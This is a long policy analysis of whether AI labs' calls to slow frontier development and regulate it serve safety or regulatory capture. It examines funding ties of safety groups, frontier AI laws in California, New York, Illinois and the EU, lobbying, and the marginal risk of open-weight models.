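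Sacks replied the next day to Amodei and Altman, who had endorsed the essay. "You guys are the frontier," he told them, and said they should slow down if their unreleased models scared them (Townhall, 2026). He told them to stop pretending that they needed permission, a suspension of antitrust law, or an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that companies pay for harm their products cause. He also thought slowing down was good business, because customers punish unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would bring huge lawsuits. Sacks argued that the two companies would earn goodwill by slowing down, and that refusing would show everyone they had only wanted regulatory capture.

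This is the best argument any critic made that autumn. The critic accepts the labs' fears as sincere and asks why the labs don't act on them.

### Why a lab might need a rule

Safety advocates answer that a lab which slows down alone does very little for safety, because it loses customers to competitors who build the dangerous system anyway. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's view that regulation works best because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". According to Lawfare, he had argued in an earlier essay that governments should step in only where markets fail, as they do when each company would act responsibly if it could count on the others to do the same.

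The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of such races by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Two players each decide whether to pause or race. Their choice depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the technology, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. For some values both pause, and for others both race. In a third case both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In a fourth the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. A rule with inspectors is most useful in the third case, because it removes the fear of cheating. Amodei in effect claims that the American labs are in that position.

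Product liability would not solve this problem. Suppose a six-month delay would cost one lab $50 billion in lost sales and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The delay would be worth $100 billion to the world. But shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. If that is $1 trillion, the delay saves them only $10 billion on average, so they would do better not to delay. Delaying every competitor by the same six months would remove most of the $50 billion cost. Sacks is right that lawsuits deter ordinary accidents, but they are a weaker deterrent when the damage could far exceed the company's value.

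The companies' behaviour gives some support to each side. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the July attack, without needing anyone's permission. In late November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had taken several steps, including delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and pausing the general release of new frontier models. By Sacks's own test, these steps should have earned Anthropic some goodwill.

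Google didn't slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. The last of them, by Google's account, ranked first on an index of coding ability. If so, the frontier was never just two companies. Freedom Bunker also reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A leader can therefore wait six weeks without losing its lead, but not the year or two that Amodei wants.

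The details of Anthropic's new policy fit this reasoning. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei asks Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. A company worried about losing ground would accept a short wait alone but ask for a long one only if its competitors had to wait too, and so would a company that wanted a cartel. In both cases, each company gains if all of them hold back, but each has a reason to cheat. Whether the restraint is a safety measure or a conspiracy depends on whether it leaves the public better off.

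Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Sacks is correct that two companies need no exemption to slow down separately, but according to the coordination argument, separate decisions are likely to collapse. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which also treats the race between labs as a source of danger, considers new legislation and guidance from regulators as ways to let competitors cooperate. Congress could also impose the same duty on every frontier developer, without asking them to negotiate with each other. This would meet the objection of Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, who wants regulation but doesn't think the head of the company winning the race should design it.

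Sacks also accused the labs of wanting regulation in place of liability. The September essay did not rule this out, but the November essay contradicts it. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas. Both positions would cost Anthropic money, and a company that wanted protection from lawsuits would not ask for either.

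China is the harder problem because an American law can't bind Moonshot any more than Anthropic's promises can, so the argument against slowing down alone applies to the United States as a whole. Amodei relies on chip controls to preserve the American lead. The New Indian Express objects that in the KU Leuven model the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe, and that chip shortages don't create this fear. The column adds that satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the September essay and said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they released. Holding back releases would not slow recursive self-improvement,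 which happens inside the labs.

### Warnings from outside management

Everything so far comes from a chief executive with a product to sell, but the fear is much older than his company. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. OpenAI began in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so none of these writers could have been protecting a lab's market share. The age of the warnings doesn't make them correct. They also helped inspire the labs, whose founders hoped to build the technology more safely than others would.

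Many of the people who worry most about AI are harsh critics of Anthropic, which would be odd if they were working for its investors. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI everywhere, which would end the company's main business. Mowshowitz, a writer who shares the fear of catastrophe, calls the safety standard that Anthropic presents to the industry "woefully inadequate". He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another "for real". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts thought the November plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, said that slowing down wasn't enough.

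OpenAI has treated some safety groups as opponents. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing to stop the company's conversion to a conventional for-profit structure, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home. It demanded his private messages about the bill, among other things. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode said that Musk was not funding it. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the episode didn't seem great.

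The subpoenas make it difficult to describe the labs and the safety groups as one movement. OpenAI had itself accused people who talk about safety of serving a competitor, a version of the charge this report examines. The subpoenas don't prove that the groups are independent of every lab, since a campaign that hurts OpenAI could benefit Anthropic.

Lab employees are a mixed case. In July 2026, workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. In his newsletter, Clark later put the total at about 1,337.

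The signatories include chief scientists and co-founders, and many presumably own shares in their employers. But they work for competing companies, including Meta, which releases open-weight models. A rule can't give each of these companies an advantage over the others, though it could give all of them an advantage over newcomers. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not specify a law, so it is hard to say who would gain.

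On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". His post drew 165 million views, according to a Townhall column by Erick Erickson, who presents the resignation as part of a campaign for regulatory capture. Erickson writes that Coxon had spent at most four months at the company, that *The Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before he posted, and that the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups receive money through an Anthropic investor's fund. He adds that in a sample of accounts that reposted it, 76 percent were foreign.

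The timing shows that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, which people who resign in protest often do. The foreign accounts are weak evidence, because most X users live outside the United States. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in Anthropic had vested, so he gave up money that a loyal agent of the company could have kept. His short stay is a fair reason to ask how much he knew about its work, but it has no bearing on his sincerity. Erickson also discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column, so its factual claims need checking against better records.

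### Following the money

The funding objection holds that the people who own Anthropic also pay for the groups demanding that governments regulate it. It centres on two rich donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Erickson's column wrongly states that Moskovitz led Anthropic's Series A, its first large investment round. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of the round named Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz among the others.

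Tallinn's tie is therefore closer than the column suggests. He gives to safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR lists that fund's recommendations among its income sources. But in 2023 he signed an open letter that asked every lab to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic was trying to build such models at the time, so an investor who cared only about his shares would be unlikely to have signed it.

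Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, donates through his foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In a post that drew nearly five million views, Bass (2026) claimed that more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock supports METR and a network of other safety groups, and concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* collected the available records without checking his claims. *Forbes* had estimated that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, donated a stake of up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic. A 0.8 percent stake was worth $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, so Bass took the top of the range as the actual amount. Good Ventures' latest tax filing shows assets of $10.1 billion but doesn't name Anthropic.

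Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. This answers the suggestion that he is enriching himself, but it doesn't fully answer Bass's point that the foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers, and that people who depend on its grants know this. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

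It is less clear how much of this reaches METR. The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy partly funds it. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, which contradicts Bass's remark about the payroll. It also says it cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). In August METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. With that many funders, METR can survive losing one, unless that one provides a very large share of its money.

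METR does accept free use of the labs' models. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was then still open to some donations from individual lab employees, so its present rule on donations is stricter. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start the organisation, partly because she thought somebody neutral should test the models.

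The funding tie is clearer in journalism. Bass accuses the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism of promoting doom with the same money. Tarbell publishes *Transformer*, a newsletter on AI policy whose *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient Giving as its main funder. The editors say that funders neither choose nor review stories. Readers have to judge that promise by what *Transformer* prints, but the editors had disclosed the tie a year before Bass's post.

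The ties are a good reason to seek a second opinion on anything METR concludes about Anthropic, but they are weak evidence that the donors want regulation to benefit their shares. The donors also fund groups that want to halt Anthropic's work, and Erickson's own column mentions a CNBC report that the company's stock market filing would list the backlash against AI as a risk to investors. Critics could reply that frightening the public advertises the product, but then praise and condemnation would both count as promotion, and nothing a safety group did could clear it of the charge.

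METR's access to Anthropic raises a more serious doubt than its funding. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it.

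The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October address part of this. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

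Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own the company's shares or depend on it financially. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, the payment is a far more direct financial tie than any critics have shown for METR. Anthropic also still chooses its own evaluators, and only a law could change that.

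## Who gains from the rules that have been proposed

Illinois passed part of such a law in July 2026. From 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer will still choose the auditor and pay the fee. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a contract as large as the one Accenture reportedly has with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

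The claim that AI labs would benefit from regulation is easier to test than the claim about their motives, because anyone can look up whom a proposed law would burden.

### Five sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) split the industry in the summer of 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53. The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI and has a chapter on general-purpose models.

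All five measure a model partly by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, tests, ability to shut the model down, yearly audit; no release if the risk of mass-casualty harm is unreasonable | No exemption; the shutdown duty covers only copies the developer controls |
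| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A short public report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | No exemption and no duty to recall a model |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Much like SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register and pay fees | No exemption; universities doing academic research are exempt |
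| SB 315, Illinois (in stages from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Much like New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | Same definitions as California and New York |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models; extra duties usually start above 10^25 operations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the threshold also tests, risk mitigation and incident reports | Exempt from two documentation duties, but only below the level of "systemic risk" |

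Suppose a chip manages 400 trillion operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, which very few startups could afford.

SB 1047 applied only if the training also cost more than $100 million. If chips rented for $1 an hour, the same training would cost $69 million and the bill would not have covered it. The RAISE Act originally had the same cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final version uses California's definition, which counts only computing operations. As chips get cheaper, more developers will therefore come under the state laws.

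Those developers won't have to do much unless their revenue is large. For each new model, they must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with a way to contact them. Many developers already put this in a model card, which satisfies the laws. Those covered must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The fines for breaking the reporting rules in California and New York apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

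The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, which cost about $14 million at the prices in the illustration. A well-funded startup can afford that, and the Act doesn't exempt developers with little revenue. The EU presumes that a model above that level carries systemic risk, as *GPAI models* explains, and its developer must run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The European rules fit the accusation better than any of the American ones do, although OpenAI lobbied to soften the Act.

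The rules are less likely to cover startups that build on someone else's model. The EU treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the model changes materially. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, this usually means that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Under the American laws, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, so a startup that lightly fine-tunes a large open model does not count as one.

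### A fixed cost, with and without an exemption

The critics' simplest argument is that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones, and this is correct if the rule does not exempt small companies. Real costs would vary, but if compliance cost every developer $2 million a year, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent.

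If the rule exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $2 million. A company just above that threshold pays 0.4 percent of its revenue.

The exemption also removes the large company's gain. Salop and Scheffman's model requires that each extra unit become more expensive for competitors to produce, and a fixed cost doesn't have that effect. A fixed cost helps the dominant firm by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones from starting, but it gives an exempt firm no reason to leave.

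Established labs would still have some advantage over a competitor whose revenue has just passed $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers already prepared for the California and New York laws will need no significant new spending to comply with Illinois's for more than a year. The firm also expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first. The newcomer has to set everything up at once, and may have to compete for auditors with labs that already work with outside evaluators. Even if this cost $10 million, that would be at most 2 percent of the newcomer's revenue, a nuisance that seems unlikely to keep it out of the market.

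California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that they were writing existing practice into law. They noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, and complained that not all developers reported consistently. This supports the former congressional staffer's suspicion that large companies want their own practices made compulsory. But the legislators also listed "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim, and the bill's $500 million revenue threshold serves that aim.

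The revenue test even favours some open-weight developers. A company that gives its models away earns little from them, so it can train a very capable model and stay below the revenue threshold. Meta can't, because the laws count the whole corporate group's revenue, including advertising. California's legislators acknowledged this gap, writing that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

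Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarises a related objection from Newsom, who complained that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings. He may have been right about the danger, but the threshold he criticised protected small developers, and a law that met his objection would have reached many more of them.

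### Duties that an open-weight developer cannot perform

A law that required developers to withdraw released models would in effect ban open-weight release, because developers can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Exempting developers with low revenue wouldn't solve this, since even the richest couldn't comply.

SB 1047 required every developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and open-source developers feared that this would include copies of their models that other people had downloaded. That common complaint is wrong about the version the legislature passed, which defines a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and all copies "controlled by a developer". The duty to report safety incidents has the same limit.

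A harder problem for open developers was SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The wording was the same for all developers, but open ones would have found it much harder to comply. If a model can give dangerous advice about pathogens, a closed lab can keep the model and filter its answers, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter. The bill required developers to assess the effects of such modifications, so an open-weight developer would have had to remove the knowledge from the model itself, find protections that survive tampering, or not release it.

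That doesn't make the ban unfair. If an open release makes such an attack more likely, the extra burden falls on the developer who creates the extra danger. If it adds little to what people can already do, the ban would mostly have protected closed labs from competition. The bill's exclusion for harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere was meant to allow for this.

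New York's legislature originally passed a similar ban. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a rule against deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or of at least $1 billion in damage. The amended Act does not include this ban.

The laws that replaced these bans require little that an open-weight developer can't do. Under SB 53, publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so the developer has to publish the same report as a closed lab. The law's cybersecurity provision covers only "unreleased" weights. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, which helps a company that can't monitor its users. Governor Kathy Hochul went further in the agreement she described when she signed the RAISE Act. In the passage quoted in Davis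 Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer may explain the limits of what it knows when it reports an incident with a model that an outsider has modified.

Europe is less accommodating to the most capable open models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, open-source developers need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk. According to the AI Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model, and its developer must mitigate the risks. With open weights, the developer can do that before release, but if someone finds a new danger a year later,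 it can only warn people and fix the next version.

Open-weight developers disagreed about the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, while Mistral, which also releases open weights, signed it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mistral's signature is some evidence that an open developer can tolerate the European rules. It doesn't prove that Mistral liked them, because signing also gave companies a simpler way to show compliance.

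### How the companies treated the bills

Most of the labs fought SB 1047, a bill they would have had reason to support if they wanted heavy regulation to crush competitors.

OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had asked U.S. senators for a licensing agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that Congress should regulate frontier models and that a California law could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. Google also opposed the bill. Meta argued that it would discourage developers from releasing open models, because they would be held responsible for what other people did with them.

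Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 on behalf of startups, though hardly any startup spends $100 million on training a model. Its better argument was that if Meta stopped releasing open models because of the bill, the startups that build on those models would suffer even though the bill didn't apply to them. The firm has also invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI, some of which do spend $100 million or more on training a model.

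In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to the bill. It wanted the state to rely more on penalties after a catastrophe and less on enforcement before one, and it opposed creating a new agency to oversee developers. Wiener accepted several of its requests. On 21 August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all of these labs, supported the bill more plainly.

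The labs' opposition to SB 1047 rules out the simple accusation that they welcome any rule that is expensive to follow. It is weaker evidence of their sincerity, because a company that cared only about profit would also have opposed the bill. SB 1047 exempted small developers, so OpenAI, Google and Meta would have borne compliance costs without gaining much over startups. Critics on either side can attack Anthropic's position, since it helped to weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm support. But a company trying to use the bill to keep out competitors would be unlikely to start by asking for weaker enforcement.

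SB 1047 would also have imposed far larger fines than the laws that followed. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so Anthropic faced a much smaller financial risk from that bill, which it endorsed in September 2025.

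In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had already signed the EU's code or an agreement with the federal government's AI testing centre. SB 53, which he later signed, lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule for reporting incidents, but doesn't accept the EU code in place of its other requirements. OpenAI's proposal would have saved money for the companies that had signed, most of which were large.

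In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. The version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports on the results, and allowed the state attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. Axios reported that a few weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version with none of these provisions.

Twice-yearly tests would cost Anthropic money and could embarrass it, so supporting them counts somewhat in its favour. A critic could reply that Anthropic already works with outside evaluators and would find the tests easier than a competitor would. Whether that matters depends on whom the bill covers. If it exempts smaller developers, as Amodei says his proposals generally do, the competitors it covers are OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI's choice is easier to interpret. It publicly supported regulation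 but preferred the version that regulators could not enforce with fines, as critics of voluntary pledges would have predicted.

### One national rule or several state rules

OpenAI called for national rules in September 2026. In July, a spokesperson had told Axios that the country needed a "coherent national framework" for evaluating new models quickly and managing their risks. It is hard to tell from such a call alone whether OpenAI wants more regulation or less, because a national law could be stricter than California's, or it could cancel California's and put very little in its place.

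President Trump has asked for federal law to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In an executive order, he told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

There is a good case for a single national rule. A developer can't train a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California affects people in Texas who had no vote on it. Fifty legislatures could also define the same incident in fifty ways, which could become a barrier to entry for small companies that can't hire lawyers to keep track of the differences, as large ones can. California accepted this reasoning within its own borders when SB 53 barred cities and counties from passing their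 own laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

The states have mostly avoided conflicting rules for frontier models. The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, revenue cutoff and definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". The rules could still diverge, because Illinois has added audits and New York, unlike California, gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules.

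The three laws put most of their costs on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If Congress preempted them without replacing them, those companies would save the most. Startups would gain more from preemption of other state AI laws, such as those on hiring software, some of which apply to much smaller businesses. Anyone who asks for preemption on behalf of startups should say which laws they mean.

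A national standard could also keep the duties and remove the duplication. Illinois already lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. The federal review of new models that Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't meet that condition. Amodei's proposal to let states go further than Congress in most areas would give Anthropic less relief than full preemption would.

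### Lobbying and campaign money

In mandatory federal lobbying disclosures for 2024, the year of the fight over SB 1047, Meta reported spending about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta, the largest American developer of open-weight models, thus spent almost ten times as much as the two closed labs together. Its figure covers lobbying on everything from child safety to advertising, and none of the figures includes lobbying in Sacramento, so they can't show who spent most on AI safety bills. But they make it hard to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic were outspending everyone else in Washington.

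Election spending has grown faster. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch one called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments for the 2026 midterm elections. It favours a national framework over separate state laws. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates who favour the AI industry.

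Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The committee said his approach to AI threatened American jobs and innovation. Large developers would have gained most from weakening the RAISE Act, since they were the only companies subject to its fines.

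Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards and that opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal standard. Super PACs must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofits like Public First Action generally don't have to, so the public knows about this gift because Anthropic announced it.

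The donors divided over how much state regulation they wanted, and the split had little to do with open weights. An investor in open-source startups funded the same committee as Brockman, the president of the closed lab OpenAI, and another closed lab funded the committee's opponents. These alliances don't match the usual story of closed labs against open-source developers. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, but he also owns a large stake in the company.

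Anthropic's donation deserves the same suspicion as the others, because the company gave the money to help elect people who would pass laws it likes. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology might do the same.

### What would count as capture

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic needs evidence of both intent and effect. For the charge that the labs want rules in order to hurt competitors, convincing evidence might include:

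- a message in which a lab asks for a lower threshold, or for a duty it already meets, because of what this would do to competitors;
- a lab that withdraws its support once legislators exempt smaller developers;
- a duty in the final law that mainly burdens competitors, that a lab fought for, and that does nothing to reduce a plausible danger.

The public record on these five sets of rules contains no evidence of this kind. The American laws exempt small companies from almost everything, and Anthropic supported that exemption in SB 53. The release bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have hurt open-weight developers most. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and New York repealed its ban about three months after Hochul signed it. Illinois passed its audit requirement unanimously in one chamber and almost unanimously in the other, which one company's lobbying is unlikely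 to explain.

More evidence supports the opposite charge, that companies have weakened the rules. SB 1047 included yearly audits, a release ban and very large fines. An early draft of SB 53 still required audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have had them start in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law requires none. New York's legislature passed a release ban and then repealed it. Each change saved the largest developers money or trouble.

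The record doesn't prove regulatory capture. Newsom gave reasons for his veto that don't depend on the companies' profits, and Hochul wanted changes because the original RAISE bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Removing the release bans also helped open-weight developers, so people who want open models protected should count it as a success. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the companies caused the changes and that the public is worse off without the stricter versions.

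Letters and drafts like those *TIME* obtained from Brussels could help settle the question of cause. Records from Albany and Sacramento showing who proposed each deletion would be much better evidence than the size of a company's lobbying budget.

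## Whether open release adds danger or security

California and New York abandoned release bans. Whether the public is worse off without them depends mainly on whether publishing a model's weights makes serious harm more likely, and nobody's finances affect the answer.

### Danger compared with what

People who argue about open models often have different comparisons in mind. One points out that a model can explain how a virus spreads, and another replies that a library can too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed to settle such arguments by estimating marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible. They divide the work into six steps:

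1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those protections.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, including defences that use open models.
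6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against its steps for assessing risk and found the analysis incomplete in six. It concluded that those six could not show by themselves that open models had made anything worse, but not that they were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues use the automated search for software flaws as their cybersecurity example. Attackers, who range from lone hackers to governments, had automated tools long before language models. They need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure isn't disastrous. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model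 for this, and they judged the marginal risk low. A closed model didn't look much safer, because its developer can watch what customers do but can't easily tell a security engineer looking for flaws from an attacker doing the same.

That judgement explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The assumption needs re-examining. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that two closed models released that April showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing in 2023. Even if the 2024 judgement about open models was correct, it may be a poor guide to their successors.

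The method can also count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found considerable marginal risk. Users can adapt an open image model to a particular person and run it on a phone, and nobody has a good defence.

In biology, the threat is that a model helps someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Much of the relevant information is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding it. They also note that information may not be the main obstacle, so controls at a later stage, such as on laboratory supplies, could do more good than controls on models.

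The models in those studies are now very old. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models first matched experts with doctorates on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60 percent. It also found that models could increasingly help with laboratory work in real time. This weakens the comparison with a library, because a library can't diagnose a failed experiment. But good answers to exam questions don't show that a novice could do the work, which takes practice with living material. The marginal risk in biology is therefore much less certain than it looked in 2024, and the worst outcome is far worse than in software.

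Whether an open release adds danger can depend on the baseline. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo was the best American open-weight model at the time, but it scored lower on a general index than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people had been downloading for almost a month (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Measured against K3.1 Pro, Ergo's release probably added little danger.

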